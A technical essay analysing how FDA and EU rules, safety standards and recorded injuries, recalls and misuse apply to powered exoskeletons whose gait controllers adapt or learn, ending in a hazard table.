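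In August 2026 the FDA cleared Eve, a personal exoskeleton for people with spinal cord injuries, which its maker restricts to level surfaces with a trained companion present. A month later Hypershell (2026) launched a full-leg consumer exoskeleton for "all-terrain mobility", which Tom's Guide's *This AI-powered exoskeleton supports your entire lower body* presents as AI-powered. The difference is reasonable because a healthy hiker can usually stay standing when the motors stop, while someone with paralysed legs can't. But this reasoning depends on who the maker says the wearer is, and a person with an unsteady gait can buy a hiking aid. An adaptive controller would then adapt to a gait that its maker had no reason to test, having excluded patients.

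### What the FDA requires of a powered exoskeleton

In June 2014, ReWalk became the first powered exoskeleton the FDA allowed on the US market. Saha recounts in *Powered Exoskeletons* that it came through the De Novo route, which is for devices with nothing comparable on sale. Indego and Ekso followed through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market.

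FDA (2015) wrote the ReWalk decision into regulation as 21 CFR 890.3480. The regulation places powered lower extremity exoskeletons in Class II, the middle of three risk classes, and sets special controls that every later exoskeleton of this kind must meet. It covers a motorised orthosis placed over paralysed or weakened limbs for medical purposes, and the FDA product description includes devices for a single joint, so our hip exoskeleton qualifies when its maker sells it to patients. eCFR's *Powered exercise equipment* describes a category that needs no clearance, but its examples are treadmills, bicycles and parallel bars, and exoskeletons have their own classification.

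Innolitics (2025), in a database of FDA decisions, reproduces the special controls. These bear most directly on the controller:

- The maker must verify and validate the software and analyse its hazards.
- Simulated-use tests must show that commands and safeguards work under worst-case conditions, and still work after durability testing.
- Clinical testing must take account of the supervision and terrain in the intended use, and must record adverse events.
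- A training programme must teach clinicians, users and companions to recognise safe environments and use all the safety features.
- The labelling must explain all available programs and all modes or states of the device.

The regulation does not mention learning, but it limits adaptive control indirectly. The worst case in a simulated-use test has to include the worst settings the controller can reach. A tester can set the hip exoskeleton's tuned strength to its maximum and try it. But Song and Kang's exoskeleton learns while in use, so nobody can list the settings it can reach, and the worst case would have to be defined by a torque limit outside the network. The labelling rule raises a similar difficulty because it is written for devices with a countable set of programs and modes.

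### Equivalence when the controller differs in kind

The FDA can find two devices equivalent only if they have the same intended use. Their technology may differ, as long as the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the evidence shows that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. This test was somewhat hard to apply to Atalante, a self-balancing exoskeleton from the French company Wandercraft.

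Other exoskeletons for paralysed people relied on crutches for sideways stability. *Feedback Control of an Exoskeleton for Paraplegics* (2018) describes Atalante, whose control software moves the legs to keep the walk stable. Early trials reached only about 0.1 metres per second, but the wearer's hands were free. If the gait software in a conventional exoskeleton makes a small error, a person leaning on a walker can often correct for it, whereas in a self-balancing exoskeleton the software has to correct for it.

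Wandercraft named Indego as Atalante's predicate, even though Indego is used with a walker, crutches or a cane. According to the company's summary, reproduced by Innolitics (2022), Atalante "does not raise any new questions of safety or effectiveness". The FDA cleared Atalante in December 2022 for stroke patients in supervised rehabilitation.

The summary FDA (2023) published for the next version, Atalante X, helps explain how that could be reasonable. Indego detects a fall and adjusts itself to reduce the risk of injury. If its power fails, the knees lock and the hips swing free, as in a passive leg brace. For Atalante X, the entries for fall protection and power failure both refer to a safety rail, which clinics must use with the device. The two controllers have little in common, but a rail and a trained operator can reduce the risk of a harmful fall to a level comparable to Indego's. The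 equivalence applies to the device together with its conditions of use, so a maker who removes the rail has to show equivalence again.

The published comparison does little to distinguish one controller from another. The table in the 2025 summary for Atalante X lists walking speed, range of motion and battery life, and for the control unit it gives the location, in the torso. If Wandercraft replaced the gait software with a neural network, every entry could stay the same. FDA reviewers receive far more than the public summary, including software documentation and a hazard analysis, so they may still have examined the controller. But another maker could not use the table as evidence that a learned controller is safe.

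The class already contains different kinds of controllers. According to Innolitics, a physical therapist configures and adjusts Indego through an app. A Cyberdyne exoskeleton, cleared in 2017, responds to the wearer's remaining hip and knee function, and people without any such function must not use it (Innolitics, 2017). One could argue that a learned controller is just another variation. The safety question for the hip exoskeleton is whether mistimed torque could make a patient fall, and that question is the same whether a person or a learning algorithm wrote the timing rule.

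For a frozen network this argument is fairly persuasive, although the clinical tests need a wider range of gaits, including some that were missing from the training data. The argument is harder to apply to on-device learning, because the machine the patient wears next month may no longer resemble the one that passed the tests. This problem doesn't arise with fixed software, and I expect a reviewer to treat it as a separate safety question.

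### The clinical record of Atalante X

Wandercraft's 2023 clearance added people with spinal cord injuries from mid-chest level down. It drew on two studies with 21 such patients, who had 24 adverse events, mostly minor skin lesions and none serious. The 2025 clearance added people with spinal cord injuries as high as the neck and people with multiple sclerosis. According to Innolitics, its evidence included a retrospective study of 33 patients with high spinal cord injuries, a study of 14 people with multiple sclerosis, and clinical records of 978 patients.

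The 33-patient study appears to be *Retrospective safety evaluation of the atalante exoskeleton in a clinical setting* (Previnaire, Baillet and colleagues, 2026), published with Wandercraft's sponsorship. Three French rehabilitation centres ran 546 sessions between February 2019 and July 2024. One patient had low blood pressure, fatigue and dizziness after three successive sessions and stopped. No patient had a broken bone or skin injury.

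These are good results, but 546 sessions can only rule out fairly common harms. When an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/n. Here the limit is about one fracture in 180 sessions, and someone who walked five times a week would complete 180 sessions in 36 weeks. The true limit is higher because sessions with the same patient are not independent. The centres also selected patients carefully, and those whose bone density was on record all met the US limit for using the device.

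Adding up the sessions assumes that the controller behaved comparably in all of them. Atalante's operator can already vary the assistance in one mode, but only within a known range, from 100 per cent down to minus 25 per cent, at which point the device resists the patient. If each device instead learned from its own wearer, the 546 sessions would be evidence about 33 somewhat different controllers. According to the 2023 FDA summary, "the current version" of the software "has been fully validated", but on-device learning would soon make that statement out of date.

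### Eve and the move from clinic to home

Eve is a self-balancing exoskeleton that can be used at home without a rail. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) shows that the agency received Wandercraft's application, K260381, on 5 February and cleared Eve on 3 August under the same regulation as Atalante X. According to Wandercraft (2026), adults with a spinal cord injury at any level may use Eve if they can operate the remote control.

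The conditions of use now provide much of the protection that the rail did. Wandercraft's *A new way to move* requires a certified companion within arm's reach and a firm, dry, smooth and level surface. It rules out stairs and ramps, and forbids crossing a public street because Eve walks too slowly. Companions must pass a physical test showing that they can keep hold of the device if the wearer loses balance.

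The FDA record lists three trials, all with a single group and no comparison device. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Self-balancing Personal Exoskeleton for SCI* describes a two-site plan for 29 participants, 24 of whom would finish. TrialX's *Self-balancing Personal Exoskeleton for SCI (WINY)* lists up to 12 more wearers, each with a companion, at a New York centre. Participants had five training sessions followed by tests, over a total of three to four weeks. The trials excluded people with very low bone density or a previous fragility fracture of the leg.

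MedPath's *Self-balancing Personal Exoskeleton for SCI (site 2)* gives the two main measures: the share of participants who could stand up, walk three metres, turn, walk back and sit down within three minutes, and the share who covered at least 40 metres in six minutes (about 0.4 kilometres per hour). Secondary measures included everyday tasks in a kitchen, a bathroom and a lift. These all concern what people can do with Eve, and none counts falls or near-falls, although the trials also aimed to show safety and the special controls require makers to record adverse events.

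Participants met the key endpoints, according to Wandercraft and to Kessler Foundation (2026), which ran one of the trial sites. Neither says how many people completed the trial, what share passed or how many adverse events occurred. At the end of August 2026 the FDA record had no summary, so the public could not use it to check the company's account.

Wandercraft (2025) reports that an earlier usability study found a median success rate of 100 per cent across 16 critical tasks, but 80 per cent for emergency extraction, which means getting the wearer out when something has gone wrong. The figure is imprecise because the protocol, in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Factors Validation Testing of the Wandercraft Personal Exoskeleton*, allowed for at most 14 participants. It still matters because extraction is the task that follows a controller failure, and at home there may be only one person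 to do it.

### Does Eve learn?

The public FDA record doesn't describe Eve's controller, but it shows that the agency authorised no predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which would have listed changes that Wandercraft could make later without a new submission. The agency authorised none for Atalante X either. Wandercraft therefore has no advance permission to alter the controller's safety-relevant behaviour through learning, though this doesn't prove that the software is fixed.

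*Wandercraft Begins Clinical Trials for Physical AI-Powered Personal Exoskeleton*, a publicity piece that the supplier NVIDIA wrote while the trials were running, says the device uses AI to "continuously adapt to a user's movements in real time". This could mean on-device learning, but it could equally mean ordinary feedback, in which fixed software corrects the legs whenever the wearer leans. Wandercraft's own statement that it customises the software to each user suggests a third possibility, tuning at the fitting. An assessor would need to ask which values change in service, what changes them and what limits them.

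Wandercraft has tried learned balance control. *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a network, trained in simulation, that makes the standing exoskeleton step to recover its balance when someone pushes it. The network worked on several Atalante units with users and dummies, although the training had used a single average patient. The developers acknowledged that theoretical guarantees were limited and that they had verified the method only by experiment. Nothing in the public record shows that Eve contains such a network. If it did, the network would be performing a safety function even with its parameters frozen, because the wearer has no crutches to prevent a fall.

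### Medical exoskeletons in European law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745) covers products that a manufacturer intends for treating, alleviating or compensating for an injury or disability. It has no special category for exoskeletons, so the manufacturer works out the risk class from general rules. An active therapeutic device that exchanges energy with the body, a description that fits a motor moving a weakened leg well, is in class IIa, or in class IIb if the exchange is potentially hazardous. Both classes require assessment by a notified body. A stricter rule puts closed-loop devices in class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines the treatment. That rule is unlikely to cover software that only times torque to a stride, but a manufacturer would have to consider it if the software measured a patient's recovery and reduced the assistance to match.

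European law is also more explicit about equivalence than the American test. A manufacturer who wants to rely on clinical data from another device must show that the two have similar principles of operation and similar properties, including their software algorithms. That wording would make it hard to support a self-balancing exoskeleton with data from one that needs crutches, or a learned controller with data from a hand-written one.

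The Medical Device Regulation does not mention learning, but it limits learning by requiring programmable systems to be repeatable and reliable. The response of Song and Kang's exoskeleton depended on where its wearer had just been walking, so it would have trouble meeting the repeatability requirement unless the manufacturer defined repeatability as staying within stated limits. The regulation also applies machinery law's health and safety requirements to medical devices that are also machinery, where those requirements are more specific than its own. On a plain reading, the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour could therefore apply to a medical exoskeleton.

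The AI Act addresses adaptive control directly. The Digital Omnibus left medical devices under the Act's high-risk duties, which start on 2 August 2028. These duties apply to a medical exoskeleton's controller if it counts as a safety component, because a notified body must assess the device. The manufacturer must keep logs and, if the controller continues to learn after sale, guard against feedback loops, in which the controller's biased outputs affect the data it uses later. For example, a hip exoskeleton could push too early, cause the wearer to step early, and then learn from those steps.

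The Act's rule on human oversight calls for a way to intervene or to stop the system in a safe state. Nobody can supervise torque commands that change 100 times a second, so in practice oversight means a stop control. If the wearer cannot stand unaided, the manufacturer has to design what happens after someone presses it. These duties may change, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices out of the Act's direct application as well.

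### Unintended motion and loss of support

Makers of medical exoskeletons can find the engineering detail in IEC 80601-2-78, a 2019 standard for medical robots that rehabilitate, assess, compensate for or alleviate impaired movement. It modifies IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment, so designers have to read the two together. The 2023 FDA summary for Atalante X lists tests to the general standard but does not list IEC 80601-2-78.

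Under the general standard, no single fault may create an unacceptable risk, and designers must arrange the controls so that nobody can start a hazardous movement by accident. An exoskeleton is meant to move the patient, so the maker has to define the intended motion before a tester can call any motion unintended. If the maker defines it as whatever the controller commands, an error the controller has learned can never count as a fault. For the hip exoskeleton, the maker could instead set a maximum torque and the part of the stride in which the motor may apply it, and keep both limits fixed whatever the network learns.

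An exoskeleton can stop supporting its wearer because of a mechanical failure or a control failure. The general standard requires supporting parts to carry their load with a margin of strength, and requires a quick and safe way to release the patient if the equipment breaks down or loses power. A strong frame is not enough when the motors hold the patient up. The standards also cover essential performance, a clinical function whose loss or degradation beyond stated limits would create an unacceptable risk. Keeping the wearer upright would count as essential performance for a self-balancing exoskeleton without a rail. A hip exoskeleton for someone who can stand alone carries no body weight, so its maker would instead consider whether a sudden loss of torque could cause a stumble.

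The rehabilitation standard has no separate requirements for controllers that learn, so it limits them only indirectly. This can work well if the maker states the limits in terms of what the device applies to the body. *Enabling safe walking rehabilitation on the exoskeleton Atalante* (2023) suggests adapting step length to the patient's effort, which could be done with a library of predefined gaits. A tester could check each gait in the library, and the transitions between them, for loss of balance, which is impossible when a network can generate any gait.

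### Workplace and consumer exoskeletons

Outside medicine, the closest safety standard is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including physical assistant robots fastened to the body, and excludes medical devices. It defines personal care robots by their contribution to quality of life, which fits a walking aid for hikers better than a lifting aid for warehouse staff. ISO has since been preparing a successor that covers service robots in general, so a maker should confirm which edition a customer or authority expects before citing a clause.

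ISO 13482 contains little about learning itself, but it requires manufacturers to deal with wrong autonomous decisions. They can make the decisions more reliable or limit the harm from wrong ones. For the hip exoskeleton, that means improving the gait network or capping the torque. The cap is much easier to demonstrate, and it also applies to decisions the network has not yet learned to make.

In the United States, ASTM International's committee F48 writes voluntary standards for exoskeletons and exosuits. They cover terminology, labelling, user training, maintenance instructions, load-handling tests and the assessment of risks in particular tasks. The standards are useful to employers choosing a device, but the core documents do not address adaptive control. A load-handling test shows only how a device performed with the settings it had at the time, so a buyer of an adaptive exoskeleton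 would need to repeat the test after a period of use, or run it at the extremes of the permitted settings.

The status of workplace exoskeletons in EU law is still unsettled. A motorised exoskeleton fits the Machinery Regulation's definition of machinery because it has linked moving parts and a drive other than human effort. But equipment that people wear to protect themselves against a health risk counts as personal protective equipment, which has its own regulation. If a maker promises that a motorised exoskeleton prevents back injuries, rather than only making lifting easier, the device may count as protective equipment as well as machinery, and the maker would then need evidence that it prevents such injuries. Purely spring-driven exoskeletons are harder to classify, but they have no controller to adapt.

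If machinery law applies, the maker can usually assess the exoskeleton without a notified body, provided a torque cap keeps mistimed assistance from causing a fall. Without that cap, a gait network that keeps learning would require assessment by a notified body. A medical version normally requires this assessment whatever the network does.

The Machinery Regulation does not exempt consumer exoskeletons, so the same analysis applies to the hiking version. The General Product Safety Regulation (EU) 2023/988 covers risks that more specific laws leave out. It explicitly addresses adaptive products by requiring safety assessments to consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where the product's nature calls for it. The regulation gives no test method and no limit for the forces on a hip.

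## Listing hazards from recorded injuries and misuse

Whichever law applies, a maker has to list a device's hazards before showing that it controls them. Injury records are a good place to start because they include harms that nobody predicted. When the FDA reviewed ReWalk in 2014, it identified nine risks, including falls, skin damage and burns, but not fractures that occur without a fall. *Risk management and regulations for lower limb medical exoskeletons* (He, Eguren and colleagues, 2017) added that risk, based on a search of published studies and the FDA's injury reports up to November 2016.

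### The FDA's count for powered exoskeletons

As of May 2026, FDA's *TPLC*, a page that brings together the agency's records on one type of device, listed 17 reports on powered exoskeletons for 2021 to 2025. Two were from 2021, two from 2022, one from 2023, and six each from 2024 and 2025.

Each report has one or more codes for what went wrong with the device. Seven of the 17 have the code for an adverse event with no identified device or use problem, and four have the code for insufficient information. Retraction problems, fires and battery problems appear twice each. Six codes appear once each: incorrect settings, an improper procedure, a mechanical problem, an unexpected therapeutic result, an unstable device and a device that tipped over.

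A second set of codes describes what happened to the patient. "Bone fracture" appears six times, "limb fracture" twice and "hip fracture" once. One report can have several codes, so between six and nine of the 17 reports involve a fracture. Chest pain, bruising, a blood clot and sepsis also appear. A code does not mean that the exoskeleton caused the problem.

BEUDAMED's *PSUR Report* (2026), which compiles FDA data for manufacturers, found 12 injury reports and no deaths from July 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with two injury reports in the two years before. The increase could reflect more injuries, more exoskeletons in use or more diligent reporting. Manufacturers can use the database to identify the kinds of harm that occur, but not how often they occur, because it doesn't record how many people wear the devices or for how long.

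### What happened in individual cases

The 2016 Rex report is unusually detailed. A person with a spinal cord injury finished a supervised session in Rex, a self-balancing exoskeleton, and noticed swollen ankles and knees that evening. X-rays the next day showed matching fractures in both legs. The maker named three likely factors: the user had osteoporosis, a spasm had pushed the heel stops back so that the user's knees and ankles no longer lined up with the exoskeleton's joints, and two added ankle braces had reduced the user's range of motion below what Rex required. He et al. also point to poor physiotherapist training and unclear rules on who should not use the device.

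Misalignment is a hazard because an exoskeleton's motor turns the leg about the machine's joint. If the wearer's own joint is a few centimetres away, some of the torque bends the bone instead of the knee. People without feeling in their legs can't feel this happening. In both fracture cases He and colleagues found, the wearer completed the session and discovered the injury later.

A machine fault can start the same sequence. *Description of two fractures during the use of a powered exoskeleton* (Rijken, Keijsers and colleagues, 2019) describes a 47-year-old woman whose exoskeleton shut down unexpectedly. This probably pushed her joints out of line with the machine's, and her left tibia, or shinbone, broke. The second patient, a 39-year-old man, broke his right tibia near the ankle without any incident that he or his trainers could identify. Rijken and colleagues recommend an X-ray whenever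 a leg swells or changes colour, and emergency training for wearers and their companions.

Fractures can also occur very early in use. Mahon, Nolan and colleagues (2024) report on a 54-year-old man who broke both tibias in his first session, which staff stopped after about 15 minutes because his knees had swollen badly. A manufacturer that expects injuries to develop only over months of use would miss this hazard.

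Some cases don't involve balance. *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events*, a review of stationary gait robots, includes a patient who trained for 18 sessions in a Lokomat, a robot that moves the patient's legs over a treadmill while a harness supports part of their weight. At the start of the nineteenth session, the patient had pain at the front of the knee, caused by a fractured tibia. A scan found low bone density, but not low enough to have ruled out the training.

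Other reports describe machine failures that injured nobody. The review by He and colleagues lists seven for Ekso, in which a part such as a foot plate or leg section came loose, or a glued ankle joint gave way. In a ReWalk report from 2013, the left hip stayed bent at 90 degrees while the right hip tried to straighten as the user stood up. The review lists the resulting injury as unknown. That report suggests testing whether a learned controller can ever send the two legs commands that are each within limits but dangerous in combination.

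Repeated complaints can lead to a recall, which in the US can mean a warning letter or a correction as well as the return of a product. ICIJ's *Recall of ReWalk Personal 6.0*, a copy of FDA data, records that ReWalk's maker wrote to customers in August 2017 after complaints of injuries to the tibia and fibula, the lower leg bones. According to RegDataLab's *Z-0944-2018 Class II Terminated* (2018), the recall covered 127 units and ended in November 2019.

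Failure First, a research programme on failures of robots and other physical AI systems, describes a more recent FDA report, from September 2024, in which a ReWalk user's tibia broke while the device was raising the person from a chair. By that account, the user did not fall and the device was carrying out its programmed movement. None of these cases required a controller error, so a maker can't rule out fractures by showing that the controller works as designed.

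### How often bones break

Unlike the FDA's database, clinical studies record how many people used the device. *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users* (Gagnon, Escalona and colleagues, 2018) describes a programme of 18 planned sessions in an Ekso for 14 people with complete paralysis of the legs. One participant fractured both heel bones and stopped after two familiarisation sessions and one training session, in which the person walked for 19 minutes and took 455 steps. One person in 14 is 7 per cent, but with so few participants the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.2 to 34 per cent.

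*Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* (Spungen, Dematt and colleagues, 2024) has the best design because it included a control group. The researchers randomly assigned 161 veterans at 15 US centres to either a wheelchair alone or a wheelchair plus a ReWalk 6.0 exoskeleton for home use. They recorded 11 fractures and linked two to the exoskeleton, neither of which followed a fall. One was a stress fracture of the foot that had probably been there already.

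The other nine fractures show how fragile the bones of paralysed people can be in ordinary life. One participant broke a thighbone while moving from a wheelchair to a toilet. Unless a maker judges each case carefully, it could blame the exoskeleton for fractures that would have happened anyway, or dismiss fractures the exoskeleton caused as unrelated.

| Evidence | Design | People | Fractures linked to the exoskeleton |
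|---|---|---|---|
| Gagnon and colleagues | One group, followed through training | 14 | 1 person, both heels |
| Spungen and colleagues | Randomised trial | 161, of whom 78 were assigned an exoskeleton | 2 |
| Previnaire and colleagues | Review of past clinical records | 33 | 0 |

These figures come from selected participants. Spungen and colleagues excluded 210 of the 424 veterans they screened, most often for low bone density. *Domestic Use of the Exoskeleton for Gait Training in Patients* summarises a pooled analysis by Miller and colleagues of 111 patients in 14 studies, which reported rates of 3.4 per cent for fractures and 4.4 per cent for falls. A rate of a few per cent is a reasonable starting assumption for people with spinal cord injuries. It is a poor guide to the risk for hikers or warehouse workers, whose bones are usually much stronger.

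### No fractures among 97 German users

ReWalk's maker, now called Lifeward, reports much lower recent fracture rates. Lifeward (2026) announced that none of 97 German users followed between 2018 and 2025 had a fracture. Worldwide, it linked fractures to 3 per cent of all devices prescribed since 2013, and to 0.3 per cent "over the past six years".

To see what zero in 97 can establish, suppose each user has the same probability p of a fracture during the period, independently of the others. The probability that none of n users has one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 per cent limit is the value of p at which a result of zero would have only a 5 per cent chance:

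(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, the limit applied earlier to the Atalante sessions. For 97 users it gives 3.1 per cent, compared with 3.0 per cent from the exact calculation.

The German result is therefore compatible with the worldwide figure of 3 per cent. If the true risk were 3 per cent, the chance of no fractures among 97 users would be about one in 19. If the risk were 0.3 per cent, the chance would be about three in four. The German data fit the lower figure better but are far from enough to establish it, which would take about 1,000 users with no fractures.

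The 97 users also differed widely in exposure, from hundreds of steps a year to hundreds of thousands, so many of them may have hardly walked. But the group also included people with osteoporosis, who are at higher risk. A rate per million steps would be more informative than a rate per user.

The worldwide decline in fractures also needs careful interpretation. Lifeward states that 87 per cent of the fractures occurred between 2014 and 2019, which leaves at most 13 per cent for the next six years. Thirteen per cent of 3 per cent is about 0.4 per cent, close to the published 0.3, so the company seems to have divided the recent fractures by all the devices prescribed since 2013, including any no longer in use. Even so, the number of fractures would have fallen by about 85 per cent from one six-year period to the next. Lifeward suggests that better training, patient selection and design explain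 the drop, but less walking or less reporting could also explain it.

Lifeward gives prospective users a more cautious figure, which is a safer starting point for a hazard analysis. Its *ReWalk Important Safety Information* lists fracture as the most common reportable adverse event, occurring in fewer than 4 per cent of users.

### Injuries that nobody reports

Many studies give no information about harm. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* found information on adverse effects in only 36 of 87 studies. In *Overground robotic training effects on walking and secondary health conditions*, 13 of 41 studies reported adverse events. The others may have had none, or their researchers may not have looked for them.

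The number of adverse events recorded depends heavily on how hard investigators look for them. *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability*, a trial of the ABLE exoskeleton, recorded 81 adverse events in 242 sessions, or about one every three sessions. The investigators judged eight to be related to the device and none to be serious. Previnaire and colleagues reviewed routine clinical records, counted only events directly linked to the exoskeleton, and found one affected patient in 546 sessions. The two rates measure different things, and the patients and machines also differed, so the rates are not directly comparable.

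Protective equipment also hides hazards. During tests of an Ekso prototype, an overhead tether caught several people who had lost their balance, in some cases after software faults or an accidental power cut, and nobody was hurt. He and colleagues warn that the risk elsewhere may be higher than the low number of falls under expert supervision suggests. A maker should therefore count every time a tether or a therapist prevents a fall, particularly if people will later use the device at home.

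Regulators can order a maker to collect better data, but getting it may take years. On the day the FDA authorised ReWalk in June 2014, it ordered a study of the device in everyday use, because a failure to prevent a fall could cause serious injury or death. The FDA's warning letter of September 2015, reproduced in Exoskeleton Report's *Exoskeleton Safety*, describes incomplete plans, missed deadlines and the lack of an approved study after 15 months. ReWalk's maker announced the start of the study in August 2016, more than two years after the device went on sale.

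### The Atalante X recall

On 3 April 2025 Wandercraft sent an urgent safety notice to clinics that used Atalante X. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025) explains that the exoskeleton could lose its balance sideways and cause the patient to fall. The US recall covered three units, in Pennsylvania and New York. The record mentions no falls or injuries.

Wandercraft promised extra instructions by 1 May and a stronger training programme. Until then, a certified operator had to keep at least one hand on the exoskeleton's handles throughout every session. The record lists the cause as "use error" and describes no change to the hardware or software.

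The French version of the notice gives some support to that classification. Wandercraft's *Urgent Field Safety Notice (FSN) Avis de sécurité Atalante X* (2025) concerns using the exoskeleton with a mobile patient lift, a hoist on wheels. The French regulator, ANSM, also published the notice in *Aides aux soins et à la mobilité (divers)* (2025), so the action was not limited to the three American units. A hoist that can roll may not protect the patient as well as the safety rail that the FDA clearance requires, even if the controller behaves as it did in testing.

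But "use error" doesn't explain why a self-balancing exoskeleton, whose main task is to stay balanced, might lose its balance sideways. The hoist might pull on the frame, the patient might lean further than the software can correct, or the gait might have too little sideways margin. The right response depends on the cause. Better training would address the first, while the others might require new software or a stricter limit on who can use the device.

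The remedy also relies on the operator for protection. Atalante weighs 80 kilograms without the patient. An operator holding the handles may be able to stop a slow lean, but would struggle to hold the exoskeleton and an adult once both were falling. Nobody can assign a performance level to an operator, so the maker would have to test how quickly operators react and how much force they can apply.

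Other recalls show that the label depends on what the maker can trace. RecallCheck's *iBOT PMD with software version 01.05.24. Personal Mobility Device* (2025) records a recall in the same month of 442 self-balancing wheelchairs that could tip over because of a software issue, and the maker could name the faulty version. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ReWalk* (2021) lists the cause as "device design" after two complaints of battery packs catching fire during charging, yet the remedy was again a letter with instructions. A remedy based on training therefore doesn't prove that users caused the problem.

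The FDA can revise a recall's cause until it closes the recall. If an adaptive exoskeleton lost its balance in a similar way, investigators would need to check what the controller had learned before attributing the fall to use error. A misplaced hoist and a badly adapted gait could easily contribute to the same fall.

### Accidents with industrial robots

Accident statistics for industrial robots mostly describe machines much stronger than a collaborative arm. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths. Stationary robots were involved in 83 per cent of them, and in 78 per cent the robot struck the worker, often during maintenance. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused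 54 of these accidents, and the injuries were mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso.

Both studies classify robots as stationary or mobile, which doesn't distinguish a fenced welding robot from a collaborative arm. The severe injury reports cover only amputations, lost eyes and injuries that put someone in hospital, so a collaborative arm that bruises a worker's hand every week would never appear in them. A low number of severe reports suggests that amputations are rare, but it is almost no evidence of whether power and force limiting works.

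*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents in South Korea in which robots injured operators over about ten years. In the best-known European case, a robot at Volkswagen's plant in Baunatal, Germany, crushed a contractor to death against a metal plate in 2015 while he was helping to install the robot. Volkswagen stressed that it was not one of the lightweight robots that work beside people without a cage.

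An integrator can still use such cases after sorting them by what injured the person and which protection should have prevented it. A robot that restarts while a technician is inside the fence points to a failure to isolate the power, and a collaborative arm also needs isolation during repairs. Injuries from a blade or a hot workpiece are fully relevant to collaborative arms, because even a low-force arm can push a sharp edge into a hand. A case in which a heavy robot breaks someone's ribs at full speed is mostly irrelevant to an arm that cannot reach that speed or force, provided its limits hold.

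For the chair-building arm described earlier, the most important injury is a hand pinched by the arm itself while every safeguard is working and the arm is moving at a permitted speed. Public statistics are least likely to include this kind of injury, so an integrator has to look for it in first-aid records, near-miss reports and the experience of workers who use similar arms.

### Five kinds of misuse

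Designers must also plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the instructions that results from readily predictable human behaviour. The records contain several examples, and adaptive control can make some of them worse.

Wrong settings are the simplest kind of misuse. One of the FDA's 17 reports is coded this way, and He and colleagues note that therapists can select the wrong command or program. On an Ekso, the therapist sets walking speed, step length and step height. An adaptive exoskeleton also has settings that its controller learns, so if two patients share one device in a clinic, the second could start with torque timing learned from the first. The maker could prevent this by returning the controller to safe starting values whenever staff register a new wearer.

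Unsuitable users are harder to exclude, because experts disagree about who they are. Of the 28 clinical trials that He and colleagues compared, 20 had a rule on bone health, but the cut-offs differed even between trials of the same device. Lifeward leaves the judgement on bone density to the prescribing physician, who can order a scan if needed. Use outside the approved group can be careful. The French centres studied by Previnaire and colleagues carried out clinical checks before using Atalante off-label for people with high spinal cord injuries, and the FDA later cleared that use.

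People will also skip supervision when it is inconvenient. Home users of ReWalk need a certified companion, and 15 of the veterans whom Spungen and colleagues screened had nobody available. Veterans who received a device used it little, and Spungen and colleagues concluded that more personal use would require changes that safely reduce the need for companions. A maker should expect some owners to walk alone, especially once they feel confident, and should test what happens if the exoskeleton stops when nobody else is there.

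Workers and carers sometimes defeat a safeguard because it gets in their way. On a robot cell, someone might tape over a scanner that keeps stopping the arm. Workers have a new reason to do this if an adaptive arm often approaches too early and triggers its protective stop. Well-meant additions can have the same effect. In the Rex case, ankle braces supported the user's ankles but took away movement that the machine needed.

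Overtrust means relying on a machine in situations it cannot handle. It is rarely reported because the only visible sign may be a companion standing slightly too far away. Adaptation encourages overtrust by making the machine feel steadily better in familiar conditions. After five smooth minutes of level walking, someone wearing Song and Kang's hip exoskeleton would have little reason to expect larger errors when the speed or slope changed.

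### Why the records don't mention learning

None of the reports, recalls and clinical studies described here attributes an injury to a learning controller. The simplest explanation is that few such controllers have been in everyday use. Most of the recorded injuries involve older exoskeletons with programmed gaits, so the absence of cases is weak evidence that learning controllers are safe.

The closest case among robots occurred in November 2023, when a robot at a vegetable plant in South Korea crushed a technician who was checking its sensor. News reports said the robot had mistaken him for a box. Attributing such an error can be hard, because it could come from a trained network or from a simple sensor that reacts to any object in the right place.

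Reporting systems could also miss cases where learning does contribute to an injury. None of the codes in the FDA's exoskeleton reports refers to learned or changed behaviour. If a controller gradually learned to apply torque slightly too early and a bone broke, the machine would still pass its self-test afterwards and every part would be intact. The person filling in the form might reasonably choose "no identified device or use problem", which is already the most common code.

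A software version number was enough to identify the wheelchairs affected by the recall, because they all ran the same software. On-device learning changes each machine separately, so the version number alone would not identify the affected machines.

Delayed discovery makes the problem worse, because wearers without feeling in their legs may not notice a fracture until the next day. Sessions in the study by Gagnon and colleagues averaged about 1,200 steps. Over that many steps, a controller that updated as often as Song and Kang's would update at least 200 times. Unless the device had saved its earlier parameters, nobody could reconstruct how it behaved when the bone broke. A useful injury report would therefore include the controller's parameters at the time of the injury, the latest data it had learned from, and the torques and joint angles from the minutes before.

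### A hazard table

The table below lists the recorded cases and how adaptation could make them worse. The third column is inference that no record confirms. An assessor can delete rows that do not apply and add severity and likelihood for the intended users.

| Hazard | Recorded example | How adaptation could make it worse | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture without a fall | ReWalk, Ekso and Rex users, some in early sessions | The controller pushes harder when a stiff leg resists | Torque cap outside the learning software; bone-density rule; X-ray after swelling |
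| Joints out of line | Rex fractures after a spasm | The controller learns from a badly fitted device | Fit check before each session; no learning after a slip |
| Loss of balance | Atalante X recall | The gait changes after testing | Tests at the extremes of permitted gaits; support that matches the instructions |
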